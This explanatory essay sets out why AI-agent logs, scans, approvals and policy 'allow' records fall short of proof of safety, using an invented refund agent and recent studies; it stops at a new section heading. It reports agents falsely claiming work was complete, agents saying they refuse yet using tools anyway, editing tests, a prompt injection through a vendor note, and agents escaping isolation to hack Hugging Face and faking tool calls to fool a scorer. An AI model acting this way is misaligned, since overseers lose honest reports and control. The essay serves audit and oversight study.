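# When audit evidence is mistaken for proof of safety in AI deployments

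## What is the difference between audit evidence and a safety claim?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of them, including logs of what a system did, results of scans for known faults in its code, approvals, test reports and certificates. These records are audit evidence, which means any record someone offers to show what a system or an organisation did. A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk of causing a named harm is acceptably low in a stated setting. Audit evidence can help to support a safety claim, and a serious safety claim almost always needs it, but people often treat having the records as proof that the claim is true. This mistake is older than AI, but it is easy to make with AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions by itself, because agents produce millions of records.

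### The refund agent

In an invented example, an online retailer lets an AI agent answer customers' questions and issue refunds of up to £150 per order, within 30 days of delivery, without asking a person. After six months, the head of operations gives the board a file containing a log of the agent's conversations and refunds, numbered without gaps, a report from a scanner that searched the agent's code and settings and found nothing, and a million "allow" decisions from a policy engine. A policy engine is software that compares each action the agent proposes with a written rule and returns "allow" or "deny". In the covering note, the head of operations concludes that the agent is safe.

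If every record is genuine, the log supports the claim that the logging software wrote down these conversations and refunds. If the firm also keeps a hash of the log (a short fingerprint that changes when anyone edits the contents), it can show integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since. Showing completeness, meaning that every relevant event was logged, requires the further premise that the agent cannot issue a refund without going through the logger. The unbroken numbering doesn't show completeness, because an event that never reached the logger never received a number. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) examines an agent's records one by one in this way, setting out the narrow claim each supports, the assumption behind it and what it leaves open. It also notes that a record can be intact and still false. Even a complete and truthful log gives the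 board no grounds for saying "safe" until somebody has read it and found that customers received what the firm owed them.

The scanner report supports an even narrower claim, that one version of one tool, on one day, compared a set of files with its list of known faults and found no match. The board's conclusion also assumes that the tool catches most of what is on its list, that the files have not changed since, and that the harms worth worrying about come from faults of that kind. I think the last assumption is the most likely to fail here, since an agent with flawless code can still promise a customer a return period that the firm does not offer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots doing much the same, filling gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, while courts, regulators and insurers leave the businesses to pay.

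The count of a million "allow" decisions measures traffic and adds almost no support to a safety claim, because a policy engine with a rule that permits everything would have returned the same million. The decisions do support the claim that the software compared each proposed action with the rule then in force and found it permitted. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing engines judge one request at a time and carry nothing over to the next, so a run of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. For example, twelve refunds of £140 to the same household would each pass a £150 limit but total £1,680.

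If word spread on a fraud forum that this retailer's agent refunds anyone who reports an empty box, the log would still be unbroken. The scanner would still find nothing, because nothing is wrong with the code, and the policy engine would still return "allow", because each refund is under the limit and within 30 days. The board would receive the same file and covering note. The log would contain traces of the fraud that someone could find by comparing it with the carriers' delivery data. But the covering note relies on the log's existence, and the log would exist with or without the fraud.

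### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have terms for describing the covering note's jump from evidence to claim. A claim is a statement that somebody wants others to accept, and evidence is the observable material that supports it. An argument explains why a reasonable person who has seen the evidence should accept the claim. The board wants assurance, or justified confidence in the claim, which requires the argument as well as the evidence.

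"The agent is safe" is a poor safety claim because it names no harm, setting or level of risk. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, observes that absolute safety is unobtainable and that nobody can argue safety without a context. A usable claim for the retailer might be that, in its UK shop, with the current model and refund rules, wrongful refunds stay below 0.5% of the money refunded. The retailer would need separate claims about refusing refunds that customers are owed and about giving one customer another's address.

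*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the auditor's side. It calls a claim about an agent auditable only if the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding are all specified. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. An auditable claim need not be a safety claim, though. Most of the paper's examples concern whether an agent's actions met a stated policy, and that policy may be a bad one.

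Evidence supports a claim only through an argument that connects the two. A policy engine's "allow" decisions, for example, are excellent evidence that the engine was running. They are evidence that wrongful refunds are rare only if the rule correctly separates rightful refunds from wrongful ones, and no number of decisions made under the rule can establish that it does. Because nothing in the record shows which of these claims it supports, anyone who cites it as evidence that wrongful refunds are rare has to state and defend the premise that the rule separates them correctly.

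Kelly writes that "evidence without argument is unexplained". Kelly reviewed safety documents from industry and repeatedly found hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident) with very little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. The same problem has appeared in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one AI safety framework for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

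Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. A single authenticated refund of £9,000 disproves the claim that the agent never exceeds £150. Under Zhao and colleagues' decision rule, one proven violation contradicts the claim that every action met a policy, whereas supporting that claim requires showing that the records captured every action and that each one conformed. Good records are therefore worth keeping even where they cannot prove safety, because they make any false claims the firm makes easier to expose.

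Graydon, a researcher at NASA, notes that further argument could replace any item of evidence, and that general theories of argument give no clear guidance on when to stop arguing and cite evidence. A test report, for example, rests on an unstated argument that the testers ran the test properly and copied the results correctly. Law handles this with practical rules about what counts as evidence. Safety engineering has to settle for something similar. A sensible place to stop is probably where the people entitled to object no longer do, provided they know enough to object well.

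### The four parts of a safety case

The document that is supposed to hold claim, argument and evidence together is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. They take four components from that definition. Set against them, the retailer's file looks like this:

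| Component | What Buhl and colleagues require | What the retailer's file holds |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A statement of what "safe enough" means for this system | The word "safe" |
| Argument | Reasons why the evidence is relevant and sufficient to show that the system meets the objective | Nothing in writing |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support the argument, with an account of how people produced them | The log, the scanner report and the "allow" decisions |
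| Scope | The system, setting, period and assumptions for which the argument holds, and the changes that call for a new one | A date and a list of files on the scanner report |

The retailer has a lot of one component and very little of another. Buhl and colleagues state that a safety case is more than a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. They presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

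Their most important point here is that the argument's objective must be an outcome. The argument may include facts about the product, such as the design's adherence to a safety standard, or about the process, such as the developer's use of the best available testing techniques, but neither can be its objective. In their example for a powerful general-purpose model, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. An objective can also be comparative, such as showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. For the retailer, the comparison might be with the staff who previously handled refunds.

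This insistence on outcomes has a history. Kelly traces the turn towards safety cases in part to the disasters at the Piper Alpha oil platform and on the railway at Clapham. Standards existed in both industries and people were not ignorant of the dangers. What the operators had failed to do was show that they had considered safety systematically. Safety cases moved the burden onto them, where previously an operator could claim safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements. (How well safety cases then do in practice is disputed.)

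Compliance still matters. Kelly also describes a prescriptive rule as a safety argument that a third party has made in advance, in which meeting the requirement implies some degree of safety. That seems right, so if the retailer wants to rely on the £150 limit, it must explain why an agent that keeps to the limit will keep losses and the number of mistreated customers tolerable. Buhl and colleagues similarly ask AI developers who cite their own safety policies to give a reason to think that following the policy avoids unacceptable risk, as well as showing that they followed it.

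### Four questions that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from letting an answer to one question pass for an answer to another. For any action of the refund agent there are at least four:

1. Does a record of the event exist?
2. Did the agent follow the rule?
3. Was the rule adequate?
4. Is harm acceptably rare?

The agent followed the rule exactly when it handled one of the refunds in the empty-box fraud, and the log has an entry for that refund. But the rule was inadequate because it never required the agent to check the parcel's weight. The entry also can't show whether harm is acceptably rare, because it doesn't record how many customers lie about empty boxes or how much the firm can stand to lose.

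An agent can also break the rule without harming anyone, for example by refunding a customer on day 31 for a parcel that really did go missing. A small shop with honest customers and no log may have very few wrongful refunds, but it cannot demonstrate this. Even an adequate refund rule doesn't settle the last question, because the agent also talks to people and the rule doesn't limit what it promises them.

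These questions get mixed up partly because different people can answer them. An engineer can usually answer the first and a compliance officer the second. The third needs someone who understands fraud and consumer law. To answer the fourth, the firm needs figures on outcomes, such as disputed payments, upheld complaints and refunds that reviewers later judged wrong. Departments that had no part in preparing the file often hold those figures.

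### What an auditor's opinion covers

An auditor examines records and other evidence and gives an opinion on whether something meets a set of criteria. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets the ground rules for auditing company accounts. The auditor works out where the accounts could be materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to sway the decisions of people who rely on them, gathers evidence about those places, and then forms an opinion on whether the accounts follow the applicable reporting framework. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. A million "allow" decisions would be enough in quantity, but they would not necessarily be relevant or reliable evidence.

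The opinion gives what auditors call reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under the same standard, the opinion does not assure that the company will survive or that its managers have run it efficiently or effectively. A company can go bankrupt three months after receiving a clean opinion even if the auditor made no mistake.

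An audit of the refund agent against the retailer's own refund policy would work the same way. A clean opinion would mean that the agent had followed the policy in all material respects over the period. It would not rule out fraud, because the fraudsters had also, in a sense, followed the policy.

AI audits can go further than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies building the most capable models. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Auditors would do both, and would be free to set their own criteria instead of validating the company's. The proposal leaves out firms that only deploy other people's models, as the retailer does, but the distinction still applies to them.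 An auditor who measured the rate of wrongful refunds directly, against a justified limit, would be reporting something close to a safety finding. How far an audit opinion falls short of a safety finding therefore depends a good deal on the auditor's criteria, and a board that receives an opinion should look at those first.

The date of an audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the retailer's supplier switches to a new model the day after an audit opinion is signed, the opinion describes an agent that no longer serves customers.

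## What can an AI agent's logs prove?

The retailer's log could settle some claims about the refund agent but not others, depending on how the firm words the claim and who wrote the log. Zhao and colleagues analyze this using a method borrowed from accountants, who, before accepting an assurance job, check that suitable criteria exist and that they can obtain the evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records settle which claim.

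Before anyone reaches a verdict, the operator and the auditor settle the four things that make a claim auditable: which policy and version it refers to, which actions and period it covers, which records can be obtained and who or what wrote them, and what rule will decide whether the claim holds. Settling the rule first stops the operator from reading the records and then choosing a test that those records pass. The source of each record matters because an agent, or the software around it, often writes the only record of what the agent did.

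Under the rule, an auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is "contradicted" if there is one proven violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, proving it requires that the record where it should appear is complete for the period. The claim is "supported" if the records cover every action and show that each one met the policy. In every other case the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

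### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case in which a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a policy, period or record.

The checkable version of the firm's statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. That policy requires a permission, called a grant, to cover each such email. The firm's authorisation server issues the grant, which names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. This version is much narrower than the firm's statement, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a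 person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes the first. The authorisation server writes the second, which lists the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes the third. The case then examines the claim under five states of evidence.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and turns on an approval step. The auditor can't tell from this whether the March claim is true, because settings don't record sent emails.

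For an email sent on 4 March, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending three seconds later, and the gateway logged delivery a second after that, with the same recipient and a matching hash. This email met the policy. Proving the claim about March still requires matching records for every other delivery that month.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window, under a user's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. Together, the gateway and server logs contradict the March claim. They show that nobody had approved the email in the way P-7 requires, though the user may still have meant to send it.

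For another email, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the reference number that would link it to other records, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed and disappeared with the server's log, so the auditor can't tell whether the email was a violation. The auditor records the verdict as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

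Finally, the auditor checks the agent's log. It has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skipped its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Until some other record shows who sent that email, the auditor can't determine whether the log is complete.

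### Why the agent's log alone can't support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that the missing fourth email is an example of a general problem. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out but never enters one that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. If the authorisation server records an approval from someone's account, they assume the account's holder gave it. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

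The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the agent sends two emails in March, each with a valid grant, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. Suppose instead that it sends the same two emails and a third with no grant, and leaves the third out of its log. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is identical either way, so a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict either way.
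4. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it hadn't. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

However long and tidy an agent's log is, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy and left no entry. So no sound rule can return "supported" from the agent's log alone. Likewise, if only the agent's team records that a person approved an email, its records could look identical even if nobody had approved it.

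The gateway's log changes this because it would record the third email. That entry would establish that the email went out, and a complete list of grants would establish that nobody had approved it.

This is also why a single violation refutes the claim, while supporting it requires full coverage. Once the gateway has recorded the email to the press and the complete grant log contains no permission for it, every history that fits the records includes the violation. Supporting the claim requires ruling out any such email, including in places where nobody was recording.

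These proofs establish conditions that are necessary for support but not sufficient. To have sufficient support, the firm would also need something like a gateway that no email can bypass. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, and they leave out sampling and materiality. An auditor might object that few firms need perfection and that "fewer than one email in a thousand" would be a more sensible claim. Sampling from the agent's log would not support that claim either, because the sample could only include emails that the agent logged.

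The assumption that the logs' writers are independent is easier to attack, because in the example other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the server. That may satisfy the firm's board, but a customer suing the firm has less reason to accept it.

### Hash chains, signatures and a second record

Firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes a £140 refund to £40 in entry 500, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute the hash in every later entry. Whoever controls the log can do that, so a careful firm gives an outside party a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a secret key vouched for the entries. Together, the hash chain, checkpoint and signature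 protect the log's integrity well.

Hash chains don't show whether a log is complete. If the agent issues a refund after writing entry 500 and doesn't log the refund, entry 501 still contains the correct hash of entry 500. An entry that was false when it was written also gets a valid hash.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, calls tools on its behalf and writes the record of the run. The experimenters gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then made aider record its runs falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a ledger outside the harness exposed the false record in each one.

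The hash chain caught nothing, as anyone who knows how hash chains work could have predicted, so the ledger's performance is the more useful result. The ledger logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes, because a harness can't do anything without causing at least one of these events. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten.

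In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged no invented or rewritten text in 84 clean records. In an earlier round, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records.

A harder deception used software that changed a failing test result to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the messages therefore also contained the false result. But the ledger's list of processes still held the failed test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

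Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Of 365 unaltered records examined, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and nothing inside those 33 showed that they were misleading.

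Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. One of the best model readers in the study flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, but also 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Yet second records are rare, and none of the 16 agent frameworks audited in the study keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

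All of this evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. The researchers were able to check the operator in one way, by comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly.

### The agent's own account of its work

Many people never open a log and instead read the agent's closing message, where it might report that the refund has gone through or that all the tests pass. The model writes this message itself. In 2026, several groups of researchers compared such messages with what the agents had done.

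In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. By this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, with 52.8% falsely claiming a full review and 27.5% not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

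Those figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. The researchers used only five scenarios and designed them to demand thoroughness because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Unfaithful claims include those that went beyond the evidence as well as those that were false. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

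The false claims often appeared alongside real work. In one session the agent merged changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request (proposed code change) the user wanted to update. A reviewer who checked the test results would have found them genuine.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service runs, which are closer to the refund agent. It compared the agents' closing messages with the state of the database afterwards. The agents reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. They completed most tasks, so about 6% of all 9,876 runs ended in a false report of success.

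In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the share of failures that agents reported as successes dropped to 3%. This suggests that false reports are rarer when a second party can verify the outcome, although Advani notes that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

Other results are mixed on whether an agent's report of completion can be trusted. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents signalled completion in nearly every run on deliberately altered web tasks, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 coding-agent configurations small repositories that each contained a tempting shortcut. No configuration took the shortcut and still reported the job done more than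 twice in 12 runs, and most never did.

The size of the task might explain the difference. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, which would matter most when finishing the work properly takes a lot of effort. But Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, which agents declared complete after little exploration, and it isn't yet clear how to reconcile the two.

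An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but courts similarly give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

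An agent's final report can also correct a misleading reading of its log. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot that included 12 runs in which a small model faced coding tasks with contradictory tests. Judged by the log alone, nine of the 12 runs ended with the agent falsely claiming to be done. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and openly reported doing so. This is a small sample from one model, but it is a good reason to keep the report even when the log is available.

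### Promises and refusals

An agent's statements about what it will do are also weak evidence. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open each of 50 files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions, then read the files in a batch each time. Without further pressure in the prompt, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions.

Shin's other results suggest that the failure is much less fixed than that zero implies. An explicit ban on batch reading brought two of the six models to full compliance and two more to at least 90%, though it left GPT-4o at zero. One correction during the session worked in all 30 cases under the default prompt. Models told to record a reason for each decision complied 97% of the time. Shin worked alone and tested models that are now old.

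A refusal can be just as uninformative. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six used their tools anyway. One repeatedly read the patient database, then tried to run code that would remove the record. The test was a pilot with one attempt per model, again on older models, and it counted any tool use as a failure. Still, Yu and colleagues reasonably caution auditors that a transcript full of refusals doesn't establish that the agent held back.

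*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It describes experiments that altered the internal workings of three open-weight models. The changes reliably pushed the models' stated judgement towards blocking an action, but had much less effect on whether the models preferred to take it.

Shin argues that nobody can reliably recover an agent's conduct from its words alone. That is true of any particular session, but the wording still contains clues. Advani found that simple statistical detectors, trained on the wording of past runs, could pick out false successes fairly well. AI judges given the same task did little better than chance because confident language misled them. A firm can use such detectors to choose which cases to look at first, but to decide a case, somebody has to compare the report with a record of what the agent did.

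### What logs are good for

Checking an agent's statements against the harness's log is one of the best uses of the log. It can easily refute an agent's claim to have just issued a refund, even though it can't show that every refund was correct. The log still needs to be read with some care, because a tool call missing from it could make an honest report look false.

Most agent systems already keep the records needed to check whether a task is complete. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, examined 12 systems and found that 11 capture tool output and nine capture file changes. Only two document a step that withholds the status "complete" until the evidence passes a check, and one of those is a benchmark. Ng and colleagues also collected 31 undisputed public cases of false completion. The collection doesn't measure how often this happens, but each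 case comes with a piece of evidence that would have exposed it, such as a rerun of the tests or a search for the court decision that a chatbot had cited.

People also use logs to reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done to outside investigators from METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

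Completeness was also a problem in this investigation, as was integrity. After METR noted gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a fuller set. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's findings, report clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. They say the agents faked the calls because they expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and had been trying out ways to tamper with them.

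According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the investigation was meant to reconstruct the agents' activity, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. Transcripts with gaps and forgeries can serve that purpose because investigators can ask for more evidence and compare sources, and they don't have to show that nothing else happened.

Such learning comes late, however. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the peak of the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came only on 19 July. OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

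## What does it show that a policy check or a person approved an action?

Many firms log what an agent did and also record who or what approved it. Some approvals come from a policy engine and others from people who click a button, like the user who confirmed the email to the press though no grant covered it. What either kind of record shows about the action depends on what information the software or the person had, and on what happened next.

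### How a policy engine arrives at "allow"

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tests one such system and explains its parts. With the refund agent, the process would run like this:

1. The agent proposes an action by making a tool call, such as "refund £140 on this order".
2. A program known as the policy decision point compares the call with the firm's rules, using facts such as the delivery date. It answers "allow", "deny" or "a person must approve this first".
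3. The enforcement point, which is software wrapped around the refund tool, waits for the answer and then runs or blocks the call.
4. The decision point writes a record with the details of the call, the result of each rule, the policy version and an identifier for the request. Some systems do this before they answer and some do it afterwards.

The record can read "allow" even though something went wrong at one of these steps. The rule may be poor, as in the empty-box fraud, or it may cover too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. A check on that step alone passes because the tool is permitted and the recipient is approved,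 but it misses where the file came from several steps earlier.

The facts may also be false. If the courier's system gives the wrong delivery date, the decision point will correctly apply the 30-day rule to it and allow a refund that is a month late. Or the facts may be true at the time of the check but change afterwards. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent validly approves a claim at $4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out, so the approval no longer covers the payment.

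Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that stores the facts each approval relied on and cancels the permission to act when one of those facts changes. In 42 scripted cases, it identified all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the actions in time, and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. The test is weak because they wrote the cases themselves and compared the controller only with a design that never rechecks an approval. They accept that checking the rule again just before payment would catch many of the same changes. The controller also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five for the simpler design.

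Enforcement can fail too. The system that Shaw tested lets a firm run a policy in an observing mode, in which calls go ahead even when the policy would deny them. The record of such a call shows the policy's verdict as "deny" and the effective decision as "allow", so a summary that counted only effective decisions would hide every violation. An agent with its own key to the payment system could also skip the decision point, and the records of its other actions would still look perfect.

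Finally, the effect may differ from the request. If the payment provider's confirmation gets lost, the software may retry a valid refund and pay the customer twice after a single "allow" decision.

### Decision records that survive a crash

An "allow" is useful as evidence only if its record survives. A decision point is fastest when it answers at once and saves the record later, but if it crashes in between, the agent has acted and the record is lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that a system cannot guarantee the record will survive a crash if it answers before saving anything.

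Beshane's prototype issues a signed receipt with each decision, showing whether the computer had finished saving the record to storage before the answer went out. On one computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for storage and about 242 when it waited. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The released prototype of Beshane's earlier design didn't reproduce its published performance claims, and Beshane rebuilt the system so that the claims could be tested.

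The signed receipt doesn't prove that the model or the policy code ran correctly, and the prototype accepts the user's identity, the model's identity and the time from the caller without verifying them. Someone who controls the signing key can also leave out recent records or show different histories to different people, unless an outside party compares them. Beshane does not claim that the receipts satisfy any law.

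Shaw's paper tests a stricter design, in which the decision point saves every decision to a hash chain before returning it. If it can't save the record, it returns an error instead. The firm can set the agent not to act in that case ("fail-closed"), or to act anyway and leave a marker showing that it had no decision ("fail-open"). Fail-open is the product's default, so a firm that wants the strict guarantee has to change the setting.

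To test whether records stayed complete under stress, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed down or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, clients received 125,112 decisions, and the chain contained every one exactly once. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed records before saving them, and crashed the database five times. The chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. The hash chains still verified every time, because losing the newest entries only makes a chain shorter. Only a comparison with the clients' own records revealed the loss.

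The faults also produced the opposite error. The chain contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting, which it does after two seconds. A fail-closed agent would not have acted on any of these, though the chain would show an "allow" for each. Shaw therefore warns auditors to read the chain as a list of decisions, not of executed actions. The tests ran on one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the checker. Shaw also assumed that operators were honest and that every call went through the decision point, so completeness here means that every decision has a record, not that every action has one.

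### From a decision to its effect

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format with four separate kinds of record, each of which may come from a different party. For a refund, a Decision record would document that the policy engine released it, a Control record that the payment service received the instruction, an Execution record that the service made the payment, and an Effect record that somebody saw the money arrive. A record of one step doesn't imply that the next step happened, and even a confirmed effect doesn't imply that the decision was right.

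The format also helps detect the refund that differs from the request. The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action performed. If someone authorised £40 and the service reports paying £400, the hashes won't match. If either record is absent, the comparison returns missing evidence instead of a pass.

AIREP grades each record separately on how far a reader can trust its origin, but no grade shows that the record is true. The lowest grade shows only that the record is well formed and internally consistent, which a forged record could also be. The middle grade shows that a known key signed it. The highest also requires a checkpoint signed by an independent witness, so that nobody can remove the end of the chain without being detected.

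Abak has mostly tested whether software implements the format correctly. All 54 commands in a release check succeeded, and an outside developer's verifier agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Nobody has yet paired record-writing software and a verifier from outside the project on the same version, and Abak reports no measurements of speed or of use in production. The format doesn't require a copy of the policy in force at the time, so an auditor may be unable to rerun an old decision.

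### When having a record passes for having an answer

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tries to measure how far wrong a reader would go by treating the existence of a record as enough evidence. It has 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record, such as signed delegation chains, tool-firewall logs and graphs of where data came from. Each case has questions about one decision by an agent, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy, what the agent was allowed to do, and what it did.

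Eight of the cases are complete. In the other 56, Solozobov removed or corrupted part of the evidence, for example by deleting the policy or the approval chain, or by making the identities in the record conflict. A scorer "overclaims" when it calls the evidence sufficient even though a necessary part is missing or unusable.

| Scorer | What makes it answer "sufficient" | Cases overclaimed |
|---|---|---|
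| Trace check | A trace of the decision exists | 75% |
| Schema check | A record in a valid format exists | 75% |
| Ledger check | A signed or hash-chained entry exists | 50% |
| Document checklist | Four familiar types of document all exist | 0% |
| Format-specific validator | The record passes the full checks for its type | 0% |
| Property-level scorer | Every property the question needs has evidence | 0% |

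The trace, schema and ledger checks all failed to detect the problem in every case where the policy or approval chain was missing or the identities conflicted. These problems matter most to someone asking whether an action was authorised.

The zero for the property-level scorer, which Solozobov favours, is less impressive than it looks. The scorer defaults to "insufficient" when a case is unclear, and two much simpler checks did just as well on whole cases. On individual properties, its accuracy averaged 56.25%, and it was right only a quarter of the time about what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. Solozobov alone built the scorer, the benchmark and the rules that generated the benchmark's labels.

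The 75% also depends heavily on the mix of cases, since a scorer that labeled everything sufficient would have overclaimed on 87.5%. As Solozobov acknowledges, the figure does not measure how often real records have these gaps. The benchmark does show that a signed, valid and well-formatted record can lack the one fact an investigator needs.

### What a click on "approve" records

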